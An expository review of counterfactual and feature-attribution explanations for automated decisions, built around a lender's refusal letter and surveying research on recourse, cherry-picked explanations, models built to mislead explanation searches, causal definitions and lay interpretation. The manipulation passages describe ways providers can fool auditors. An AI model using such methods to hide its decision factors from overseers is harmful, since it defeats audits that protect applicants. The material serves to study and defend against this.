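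Methods can find different valid changes because some aim for the smallest total change, some for the fewest features and some for the most realistic result. Brughmans and colleagues point out that the harm from these differences depends on whether the people involved want the same thing. A doctor and a patient usually do, so a second explanation may simply give them more information. But a bank picks which explanation to give a customer it has turned down, and the two often want different things.

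A provider that uses only one program can still influence which change is reported through how it scales the data. Barocas and colleagues describe one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and a competitor whose data make $10,000 equivalent to a year. Suppose an applicant would qualify with both lenders if she either earned $8,000 more or had one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her she needed another year in her job, because it counts $8,000 as 1.6 years. The second would tell her she needed more income, because it counts $8,000 as 0.8 years. Neither lender has done anything improper, but neither scale has much to do with how hard the changes would be for her.

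The provider also chooses the target in the search objective. Lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend, so a letter has to describe what would have secured a loan at a particular rate. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose the rate likely to earn it the most. The customer might follow the advice and take an expensive loan without learning that a different change would have got her a cheaper one.

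They think that the effort a change would take is a better measure than its size relative to the data. But effort varies from person to person, and a lender could measure it only by learning about people's health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy. They also warn that if a lender always names whatever is easiest to change, an applicant could come to believe that she had controlled the result when it depended largely on her race.

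In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer the nearest change. They showed 20 online workers a series of imaginary loan refusals, each with two changes that would have led to approval, and asked which was more acceptable. The workers chose the nearer change in 63.81% of cases, when guessing would have given 50%. This figure is weak evidence of how often people prefer the nearest of *all* possible changes, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs in which they expected the nearer change to take more effort.

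The workers chose the change the researchers had estimated to be easier only about 36% of the time, so these estimates did worse than plain distance. One worker said they would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan. In a follow-up, 41 people first made a series of choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. When the researchers weighted distance by these personal estimates, people preferred the nearer change 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One would not consider any change that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

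The loans were hypothetical, and people were asked which change they would rather make. For recourse, the results suggest that "smallest" should mean smallest for the applicant. An overseer can't use that standard, because the features in a letter would then depend on the applicant's preferences as well as on the lender's rule.

### Choosing with a motive

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whose bank refuses him a loan. He would have got it if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. In their example, age weighed most heavily in the decision, and the change in age was the smallest. But a bank that offers only advice its customers can act on would tell him about his debts and income instead.

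They compare this with a fire that spread quickly through a block of flats because the developer had used flammable materials in breach of the regulations. If the landlord could mention only things the tenants could have changed, he would have to say that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls. That might be true, but it would shift responsibility from the developer to the tenants.

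Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the wider problem explanation hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it gives a result they can publish. The researchers may not intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, a company that generates thousands of valid changes and adjusts its filters until the results look reasonable may end up with explanations that suit it. It could even give customers, regulators and its own managers different explanations of the same decision, all of them valid.

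*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that minimal-change explanations are a good place to start because they are short enough for people to grasp, but it also analyses how they can hide biases. It holds that an adequate explanation must be one its recipient can understand and must give her what she needs to judge fairness.

An auditor may not be able to tell from an explanation's quality that it was cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues defined cherry-picking in terms of the set of explanations that a stated procedure allows and a measure of how well each one serves the provider's purposes. They then compared cherry-picked explanations with ordinary ones on the usual measures, including closeness, the number of features changed and realism. The ordinary explanations often varied so much that the cherry-picked ones did not stand out statistically. Even full access to the procedure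 may not help, because a provider can use a procedure with enough adjustable settings to make a deliberate choice look routine.

They conclude that standardising the procedure and making its results reproducible is better than looking for manipulation afterwards. Our lender could publish its spreads, its target and its list of permitted features before making any decisions, so that a reviewer could rerun the search and get the same letter. This would stop the lender from choosing case by case. The published settings could still keep postcodes out of every letter, but the reviewer would be able to see that they did.

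A provider can also shape the model itself. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates this for four common search methods, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. These searches improve on a starting point in small steps, so a model can be built to make them stop at a distant change when a much nearer one exists. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), the searches found changes of similar difficulty for two groups of people, which made the models look even-handed. After a slight alteration to a person's details, the same searches found far easier changes.

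An auditor who checked only that each change was valid would miss this. Searches guaranteed to find the smallest change would be harder to fool, and *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* recommends work on them. It tested only neural networks and leaves open whether simpler models, such as decision trees, are also vulnerable.

### An experiment on leaving out race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how much an omission from an explanation can affect people with relevant training. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules summarising a whole model, rather than minimal changes. One rule classed a defendant as risky if the current charge was a felony and the defendant had previously been arrested and missed a court date.

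The participants were law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 of them which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, and previous jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to include. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants they had set aside for testing.

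They also produced three sets of rules, each of which matched the model's answer for 97% to 99% of defendants. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
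| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First rule set | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second rule set | No | No | 70% |
| Third rule set | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is much less likely to be chance. In their written reasons, the students also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They seem to have assumed that if the rules didn't mention race, the model didn't use it, even though the researchers had warned them that the rules described correlations, not causes. Another six students could ask for different sets of rules, including rules organised by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

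The percentages can't be carried over to minimal-change explanations. A set of rules presented as a summary of a model gives readers some reason to think it covers everything important. A letter about one applicant isn't presented that way, so a reviewer might read it more cautiously. But a letter can more easily leave something out and still be accurate. The rules could omit race and still match the model only because other facts about the defendants were correlated with race closely enough to substitute for it. The lender's letter can omit the postcode without any substitute, because an income of £38,000 would have been enough.

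## Why the feature that would flip a decision may not be the one that drove it

The lender correctly told its applicant that an income of £38,000 would have secured her loan, but her income may not have counted most against her. People who ask what drove a decision may want to know which feature contributed most to the score, which feature was necessary (changing it alone would have changed the decision), or which features were sufficient (their values guaranteed the decision whatever the others were). One minimal change answers only part of the question about necessity, and the feature it changes can be one that contributed little to the score.

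### Points lost and points needed

Suppose a typical successful applicant earns £40,000, owes £6,000 and lives in an unflagged postcode. Under the lender's rule, that person scores 40 − 12, or 28 points. Our applicant scores −6, which is 34 points lower.

| Feature | Our applicant | Typical successful applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £32,000 | £40,000 | 8 |
| Debts | £9,000 | £6,000 | 6 |
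| Postcode | Flagged | Unflagged | 20 |

Her postcode lost her more points than her income and debts combined, but the search behind the letter finds only the smallest change that would gain her the 6 points she still needed. If the postcode flag took off 26 points instead of 20 and she earned £38,000, she would still score −6, and the letter would still recommend earning another £6,000.

A compliance officer who suspects that postcodes weigh too heavily would learn more from the last column of the table than from the letter. But the figures in that column depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If she were compared with her neighbour in the same flagged postcode, the column would show no points lost to the postcode. Feature attribution therefore also relies on a foil, the comparison case that someone has to choose.

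### When a large share of the score changes nothing

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, worry about the opposite mistake, mistaking an attribution of the score for an explanation of the decision. Suppose a second applicant earns £20,000, owes £20,000 and lives in a flagged postcode, which gives her a score of −40. The flag again accounts for 20 points of the gap between her score and the typical successful applicant's, but without it she would score −20 and the lender would still refuse her. The attribution is 20 points for both applicants, although the postcode was necessary only for the first applicant's refusal.

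The flag is still relevant to the second applicant. If each of her three features can only change to its typical value, no single change gets her the loan, but changing any two does.

Fernández-Loría and his co-authors also construct a rule in which the feature with the largest SHAP share has no effect on the decision. The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. Features A and B each add 1 point, and each adds another 10 if feature C is also present. With all three present, the score is 22, of which SHAP assigns 10 points to C and 6 each to A and B. But C adds points only when A or B is present, and either one is already enough for a yes, so removing C never changes the decision.

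An obvious remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. SHAP in effect switches the features from their typical to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch changes the output. For our first applicant, any one typical value would have been enough for a loan, so the output changes to a refusal only when the last feature is switched. Each feature is last in a third of the orders and gets a third of the credit. The postcode no longer gets more credit than the other features, because its extra 14 points made no difference to whether the lender refused her.

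Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a borrower may not be able to tell from these shares whether changing one feature would be enough for approval. They simulated a lender using records of 71,938 three-year loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. For one refused loan, they allowed only the amount and the borrower's income to change, each to its average. Either change was enough for approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the borrower needed both changes. SHAP gave each feature half the credit in both cases.

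Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. In their simulation of a charity's mailing campaign, a household's average past gift had a negative attribution in the model that predicted how much it would donate. Yet this feature appeared in all six minimal changes they found for the decision to write to that household. A feature can raise the output in some combinations and lower it in others, so its average effect may be close to zero or have the wrong sign.

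These are good reasons not to treat an attribution as a list of things to change. They are weaker reasons to think that a necessary feature was an important one, because necessity depends on how close the case is to the decision boundary as well as on what the feature contributes. In another of their simulations, a made-up firm wanted to advertise to people over 50 and guessed their ages from the Facebook pages they had liked. The system selected a 34-year-old, but would not have done so if the user had not liked any one of five pages, which were for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and a site called Brain Pickings. The model put the chance that the user was over 50 at 42%, and the threshold was 41.1%, so removing a page had to lower the estimate by only about one percentage point to change the decision. Another user could like the same five pages and score 90%, without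 any one of the pages being necessary.

SHAP's results did vary between runs, because with so many pages it has to estimate the shares by sampling. In five runs for this user, only the Paul McCartney page made the top three every time.

The method that Fernández-Loría and his co-authors prefer also needs a comparison, because someone has to choose the value that replaces the real one. One refused borrower had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, and reducing the loan to the average would have led to approval. But the request was only $123 higher than those of otherwise similar approved borrowers. With that comparison, the loan amount dropped out of the explanation, and the only reason left was income, which was $32,568 below the model's prediction.

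### One refusal under three rules

A simpler lender records only whether debts are high and whether the postcode is flagged. An applicant has both problems, and the lender refuses her. Here are three rules it might be using:

| Debts | Postcode | Refuse only if both | Refuse if either | Check postcode first, then debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Flagged | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal, debts never checked |
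| Low | Flagged | Approval | Refusal | Refusal, debts never checked |
| High | Unflagged | Approval | Refusal | Refusal |
| Low | Unflagged | Approval | Approval | Approval |

Under the "both" rule, the applicant would have got the loan if either her debts had been low or her postcode had not been flagged. Both features were therefore necessary for the refusal. A letter that mentions only her debts is accurate, but it leaves out her postcode, which mattered just as much.

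Under the "either" rule, an auditor who changes one feature at a time will see a refusal every time and may conclude that neither feature matters. In fact each is enough to cause a refusal by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination. A search that can change several features together will reveal both, because it will find that the applicant would be approved with low debts and an unflagged postcode. If the lender has barred the search from changing postcodes, it will find no change that leads to approval.

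Attribution can't distinguish between these two rules. Under the "both" rule, the refusal appears when the second feature switches, and under the "either" rule, it appears when the first one does. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can switch gives each feature half the credit in both cases. Minimal changes are more informative here, provided the reader sees all of them.

Both methods fail on the postcode-first rule. Its program detects the flag, refuses the applicant and stops, so her debts played no part in this refusal. Philosophers call this preemption: one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. But the two rules give the same decision on every input, as the last two columns of the table show, so no experiment on the inputs can tell them apart. Someone would have to read the code or a log of which check ran.

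The difference between the two rules doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the lender's decisions or learn what to change to get a loan, but it matters to a reviewer who has to say why the lender refused this particular applicant. If the lender wrongly tells the reviewer that it refused the applicant because of her debts, every test the reviewer runs on the inputs will still be consistent with that explanation.

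### How minimal changes and sufficient sets fit together

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves an exact relation between the changes that would flip a decision and the sets of features that guarantee it. In the paper, "minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous, whatever the size of the change. A minimal sufficient set is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any value were removed. A minimal change is a set of features that could flip the decision if they took other values, but could not if any feature were left out.

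The relation uses hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. Ignatiev and his co-authors proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and vice versa.

| Rule | Minimal changes | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
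| Refuse only if both | Debts; postcode | Debts and postcode together |
| Refuse if either | Debts and postcode together | Debts; postcode |
| Check postcode first | Debts and postcode together | Debts; postcode |

A set of values that guarantees the refusal must include the value of at least one feature in every change that would flip the decision. Otherwise, the applicant could make one of those changes while leaving every value in the set alone, and the lender would approve her, which contradicts the guarantee.

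A feature that can flip the decision by itself belongs to every sufficient set, so a one-feature explanation is quite strong evidence that the feature was involved. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, adds that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. A complete list of minimal changes therefore includes every feature that helps to guarantee the decision, while a single change can omit nearly all of them.

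The number of minimal changes that a single explanation leaves out depends on the data. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made up of many small decision trees on six data sets and listed every minimal change for every case. The average was 2 per case for lending records, about 12 for census records and about 67 for German credit records. A letter that gave a German applicant one change would therefore omit about 66 others on average. Compiling the lists took about 17 seconds per case for the German records and 3 seconds or less for the others. So lenders using models of this size could feasibly provide the complete list of causes that Baron wanted, although few applicants would read 67 items.

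An overseer could make more use of such lists. In another experiment, Ignatiev and his co-authors trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. Attribution methods highlighted pixels all over the image, including some at the edges, but didn't show why the edge pixels mattered. The list of minimal changes showed that altering a single edge pixel was often enough to flip the answer. The fakes tended to have a few stray grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to detect them.

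The theorem covers changes that lead to any other outcome. This makes no difference when the only outcomes are approval and refusal. But if the lender also sets interest rates, the theorem relates the sufficient sets for a refusal to the changes that would have got the applicant some loan, whatever its interest rate. Those sets don't determine which changes would have got her a low-interest loan.

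The theorem doesn't help with preemption either, as the last two rows of the table show. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) demonstrates the relation on rules that a program checks in order, like our postcode-first rule. But its definitions refer only to the rules' predictions, so two lists that always make the same predictions get the same explanations.

### Definitions that look at the steps in between

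*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies Joseph Halpern's definition of explanation to AI systems. The definition has a sufficiency part and a necessity part. Roughly, a set of facts explains an outcome if the facts guarantee it in every situation the person asking considers possible, and if at least one of them is part of an actual cause of it. The explanation must also contain nothing superfluous.

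They illustrate it with an election in which one vote out of three is enough to win. Any one vote for the winner explains the victory, even if all three voters chose the winner and no single vote was necessary. Similarly, under our "either" rule, the flagged postcode and the high debts each explain the refusal on their own. Under the "both" rule, only the two together explain it. But if a reviewer already knows that the applicant's debts are high, she can rule out cases with low debts, and the postcode alone is a full explanation *for her*. The applicant, who may know nothing about the rule or the lender's records, could need both facts.

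Chockler and Halpern illustrate preemption with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, so her throw wasn't necessary. Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us keep some facts as they were while we change others. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

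The same reasoning works for the postcode-first rule. The debts check never ran, so it did not refuse the applicant. If we hold that fixed and remove the postcode flag, nothing refuses her, so the postcode caused the refusal. Lowering her debts would have changed nothing, whichever other facts we held fixed. The definition gives the right cause only because we described the two checks as separate steps. If we had described only which inputs lead to which decisions, there would be no such steps to hold fixed.

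Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a case in which this matters morally. Billy rejects every job candidate who is religious, and Cindy rejects every candidate who isn't. A religious candidate applies and Billy turns him down. If the candidate had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected him instead. A search for a change to that feature that would get him the job therefore finds nothing, and a fairness test that checks whether the outcome depends on religion will find nothing wrong. Yet religion is why this candidate didn't get the job. Beckers counts it as an actual cause and proposes testing fairness by that standard.

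Beckers places actual causes between sufficient explanations, which state what guarantees an outcome, and counterfactual explanations, which also state what would have guaranteed a different one. An actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation in which at least one alternative value could not have replaced it. In his example, a bank lends to anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 would get the loan on her savings alone, so her income isn't necessary. But her income also guarantees the loan by itself, which an income of 200,000 would not. This matters if she plans to change jobs and spend her savings.

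Beckers also wants explanations to state which variables they assume nobody will interfere with. Suppose savings rise by 3 for every 10 of extra income. A loan applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 needs an income of just over 100,000 if her savings stay the same, but only just over 85,000 if they grow as usual. If she is told the lower figure, raises her income to it and spends the extra savings, she won't get the loan. Beckers proves that when no input affects another, his different notions of sufficiency become identical, and so do his notions of counterfactual dependence. Methods that assume independent inputs therefore can't express the difference between the two figures.

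Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what counts as a cause in some very simple cases. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's latest definition, Jane's dose is not a cause of his death. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's dose becomes part of a cause, although neither woman did anything different. Dyrkolbotn finds this strange and suggests treating anything that contributed as a cause. This definition is closer to what attribution measures, and under it the flag's 20 points against our second applicant would be a cause of her refusal. An overseer who reads that a feature "caused" a decision should therefore ask which definition the tool uses and which alternatives it allowed.

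### Testing the features that attribution ranks highest

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) measured how often highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient in real data. They took the rankings from SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one case and reports the weights. To test necessity, they let a search program change only the feature in question and counted how often it found changes that flipped the decision. To test sufficiency, they froze that feature, let the program change everything else, and measured how much less often it succeeded than when it could change every feature.

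They ran these tests on 200 cases from each of three data sets. In the German credit records, which have 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. Sufficiency was close to zero there and in the census records, because the program could flip almost every decision without changing the top feature. The Lending Club records have one dominant feature, a grade that the company gives each loan. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the researchers asked for one flip per case, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough. But sufficiency stayed below 20% when they used a search program designed to find varied changes.

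The rankings were still somewhat informative, since features with higher attributions were generally more necessary, with one exception in the census records. The tests were also strict. No single feature out of 20 is likely to guarantee a decision. The researchers sometimes asked for up to eight different flips per case, which a yes-or-no feature can't supply because it has only one other value. In a rule like our "either" rule, each feature would score zero for necessity even though either one is sufficient, so some of the low scores may reflect redundancy. Chockler and Halpern make a related criticism of the definition behind the tests, under which only all three votes together would explain the election.

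Mothilal and colleagues examined a neural network that used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would need a hospital bed. LIME and SHAP had agreed fairly well on the smaller data sets, but here their rankings were almost unrelated. Changing the feature LIME ranked third flipped almost twice as many predictions as changing the one it ranked first. In about a quarter of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's urgency score. LIME also ranked patients' complaints above demographic features such as race and gender, so a reviewer who saw only this ranking might have thought the model fair. Demographic features ranked much higher when the researchers ordered features by how often they appeared in minimal changes.

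Counting appearances in this way turns a set of minimal changes into a kind of attribution. In the German credit records, the resulting scores had a correlation of less than 0.25 with SHAP's and LIME's, and sometimes a negative one. Ignatiev and his co-authors found more overlap in their images of digits, where about 40% of the pixels in the smallest changes were also among SHAP's most important. But *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, published in 2023, proves that the two kinds of score are equivalent under certain conditions on which changes one counts. They agree on our first applicant's refusal, which would have been flipped by changing any one of three features to its typical value. Each of the three appears in one change, and SHAP gives each a third of the decision.

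### Backups inside a neural network

Under the postcode-first rule, a log can show which check led to an applicant's refusal. A neural network has no such readable log, so researchers intervene on its parts. They switch off a component, or replace its activity with what it would have been for a slightly different input, and see whether the output changes. This applies the minimal-change method to the network's parts instead of its input, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that it has the same blind spots.

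In a case of overdetermination, two components might each push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one makes little difference because the other is still pushing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time may discard both. Preemption also occurs. Researchers have found "backup heads" in language models, which take over when someone disables the component that normally does the job, and a similar "Hydra effect". According to Mueller, simple tests will find the main component but miss the backup unless the main one is already off. But they will find the main component only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. In our postcode-first rule, the debts check replaces the postcode check completely, so disabling the postcode check would leave the refusal in place. Only someone watching the debts check would notice that it had started to run.

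Mueller also points out that a cause of one step in a chain may not be a cause of the final result. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because he ducked. But he doesn't survive because of the boulder, since he would have been fine without it. Likewise, a component in a network can affect a later component that affects the output, even though switching off the earlier one leaves the output unchanged. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore miss how the model reached an intermediate step.

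Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier researchers had identified an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their map of the model didn't include what produced it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output and found a chain in which early features detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect *increasing* lists.

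Testing every combination of components would catch the redundant ones, but there are far too many to test. Mueller suggests adding components to the test set step by step, using more varied inputs, and switching components on where they are normally inactive as well as off where they are active. Switching components on would expose the two that mask each other, because either could produce the effect by itself.

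When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how often researchers miss causes in this way. Nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and the effects of several components usually add up, so a test can detect each one's share. Testing one component at a time keeps the search manageable and may miss only a few causes, but Mueller cautions that these omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, such tests will keep missing the same kinds.

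## What people infer about causes from these explanations

The applicant can't test the lender's rule. She has only one sentence about an income of £38,000, and she will interpret it as people usually interpret statements about what would have made a difference. She may draw conclusions about what the model used, what causes outcomes in the world, or how the model will decide the next case, and she can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

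| Belief about | What a reader may conclude from the letter | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Income counted most against her | Her postcode cost her more points |
| The world | Earning more makes people likelier to repay | The letter is no evidence of this, since the rule may rest on a correlation |
| The next case | The lender will approve anyone who earns £38,000 | It will do so only if their debts are at most £9,000 in a flagged postcode, or £19,000 in an unflagged one |

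Most experiments measure only one of these beliefs, and the results for one show little about the other two.

### From "if only" to "because"

*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes a study about a runner who takes a legal painkiller for a sore ankle, feels tired as a side effect and loses her race by milliseconds. When people knew she could have taken a painkiller without side effects, they tended to think the one she took played a strong part in her defeat. When they knew the alternative had the same side effects, they thought the one she took played a weaker part. The race and the painkiller she took were the same in both versions.

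A minimal-change explanation describes an alternative with a better outcome, like the painkiller without side effects. An "even if" statement should have the opposite effect, making a factor seem less important. For example, the applicant with a score of −40 lost 20 points because of her flagged postcode. The lender could truthfully write that it would have refused her even without the flag, and she would probably conclude that her postcode hardly mattered.

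When people make up their own explanations, they often name different events after "if only" than after "because". Byrne gives the example of a man who drives home by an unusual route and is hit by a drunk driver. People tend to say that the crash would not have happened if he had taken his usual route, but that the drunk driver caused it. In another study, a woman picks one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard multiplication problem inside and fails to solve it in her head within 30 seconds. When people completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if", they mostly mentioned her choice of envelope. When they completed "it happened because", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as her choice.

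Byrne's explanation is that people thinking "because" look for a strong cause that tends to occur with the outcome, while people thinking "if only" look for whatever is easiest to imagine being different. That is usually something exceptional, something a person did, or something within a person's control.

This seldom misleads anyone in conversation, because people who discuss the man's route home also know about the drunk driver. The applicant doesn't have that background knowledge. If the lender's program may change only what applicants can control, she learns about a factor within her control, like the route home, but not about causes outside it, like the drunk driver.

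### How people pick one cause among several

When people mention only one or two of an outcome's causes, their choice follows a pattern. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, describes an experiment in which two balls each had to get past a barrier to reach a third ball and knock it through a gate. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got past. When both balls were needed to move the third, people said it went through the gate because of the ball that had been unlikely to get past. When either ball would have been enough, they picked the one that had been likely to get past.

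*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* summarises a theory by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe that accounts for this reversal. In this theory, people imagine a possible cause as absent or present, roughly in proportion to how likely each is. When they imagine it absent, they keep everything else as it was and check whether the cause was necessary. When they imagine it present, they let everything else vary and check whether the cause would be sufficient.

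Suppose the simpler lender, with its "both" and "either" rules, has refused an applicant with high debts and a flagged postcode. Suppose also that a quarter of its applicants have a flagged postcode, three quarters have high debts, and the two are unrelated. Under the "both" rule, the flag was necessary for the refusal, and three quarters of applicants with the flag are refused because they also have high debts. The flag's strength as a cause is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.44 for debts. Under the "either" rule, each feature is sufficient but not necessary, so its strength equals the proportion of applicants who have it.

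| Rule | Flagged postcode | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Refuse if either | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The figures rest on the simplifying assumption that people imagine each possibility exactly as often as it occurs. The theory predicts that someone who knew the rule would blame the postcode in the first case and the debts in the second. A program that searches for the smallest change does not make this calculation. Under the "both" rule, it would name the debts if someone had set a shorter distance for them than for the postcode.

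Listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of cause. Kirfel and colleagues imagine a flatmate, Suzy, who had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and knew only one of them well. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most of us would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. In two experiments, Kirfel and colleagues found that people do reason this way. If they knew whether both causes were needed, they could infer from an explanation which cause was unusual, and if they knew which was unusual, they could infer whether both were needed. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reproduces these inferences with a mathematical model of a listener who considers what the speaker would have said in each situation.

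Such inferences are reliable only if the speaker chooses causes the way people normally do. Suppose a compliance officer knows that the lender refuses only people who have both problems, and she reads a letter saying that an applicant would have got the loan if their debts had been low. If she treats the letter like Suzy's remark, she will infer that high debts are unusual among the lender's applicants, but three quarters of them have high debts. Kirfel and colleagues tested "because" statements attributed to people, so it remains to be shown that readers treat a program's "if" statements the same way.

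People also expect a cause to matter in other cases. *Plural Causes* describes theories in which people judge a cause by how robustly the outcome depends on it across many imagined situations, especially normal ones. Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, tested this idea on the 2020 US presidential election. Using tens of thousands of simulated elections, they calculated how strongly a Biden victory in each state correlated with his winning the presidency. The results accurately predicted how far 207 Americans thought each state had caused his win. If readers of the lender's letter take income to be the cause in this sense, they infer from one applicant's case that income influences the decisions for many applicants.

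### Beliefs about what the model used

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. They showed the participants a model's low score for Alex, a credit card customer who wanted a higher limit, and the smallest changes that would have raised the score. All nine understood what Alex would have to change. But when asked which three features had affected his score most, seven treated the features in the smallest change as the most important. Four also inferred from the direction of a change how the feature's present value had affected the score. One reasoned that if a feature had to increase, it must have counted against Alex.

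More information did not reliably help. The interviewees later saw the minimal change next to a feature attribution and curves showing how the score would vary with each feature. Many settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and either used the others to confirm what they already thought or ignored them. One still thought the features in the minimal change were the important ones after reading about the attribution.

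An earlier survey of 200 people is more favourable to minimal-change explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed people four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of disease. For each kind, participants judged one statement that could be settled from the explanation and one that could not. They found minimal changes harder to understand than a ranking of features or a plot of the decision boundary, but were less likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Across all four kinds, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation did not settle the matter.

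Some of the contrast between the two studies may come from how they asked their questions. The survey always offered "cannot infer" as an answer, whereas the interviewers asked which features mattered most, which implied that the explanation would show this. The lender's letter doesn't offer that option either. Nine interviews can't establish how common the mistake is, but they show that people easily make it when nobody warns them.

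### Beliefs about what causes outcomes in the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked whether these explanations change people's views about the world outside the model. In their first experiment, 93 online volunteers advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, by considering nine factors: education, job sector, hours of sleep, owning a smart watch, owning an office plant, having expensive haircuts, having expensive clothes, skiing several times a year and renting a penthouse. Some of these plausibly raise a salary, some seem irrelevant and some are things well-paid people buy.

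One group heard nothing about AI. Another heard that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also got an explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The first rating measures belief about correlation. Tešić and Hahn used the second to measure belief about causes, because it makes little sense to recommend a plant for this purpose without thinking it would raise his salary.

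| Group | Expected people with the factor to earn more | Would recommend it to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Lowest | Low |
| AI prediction | Higher | No clear difference from the group above |
| AI prediction and explanations | No clear difference from the group above | Higher |

Hearing that an AI system used a factor was enough to make people think the factor was associated with higher pay. The explanations did not strengthen that belief, but they made people more willing to recommend the factor. This effect was small, with participants' group accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The explanations had no significant effect on recommendations for education and job sector, perhaps because those ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise.

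The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people, half of whom received a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor associated with higher salaries may not cause them. For people who saw explanations, the note added that the explanations described these correlations. Explanations again made people without the note more willing to recommend the factors, but the note lowered that willingness to the level of the groups that saw the AI's prediction without explanations.

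Tešić and Hahn found that people who read both the explanations and the note were still readier to recommend the factors than people who heard nothing about AI. This time, so were people who heard only the AI's prediction. So the note removed roughly what the explanations had added, but not the influence of hearing that an AI system used the factors.

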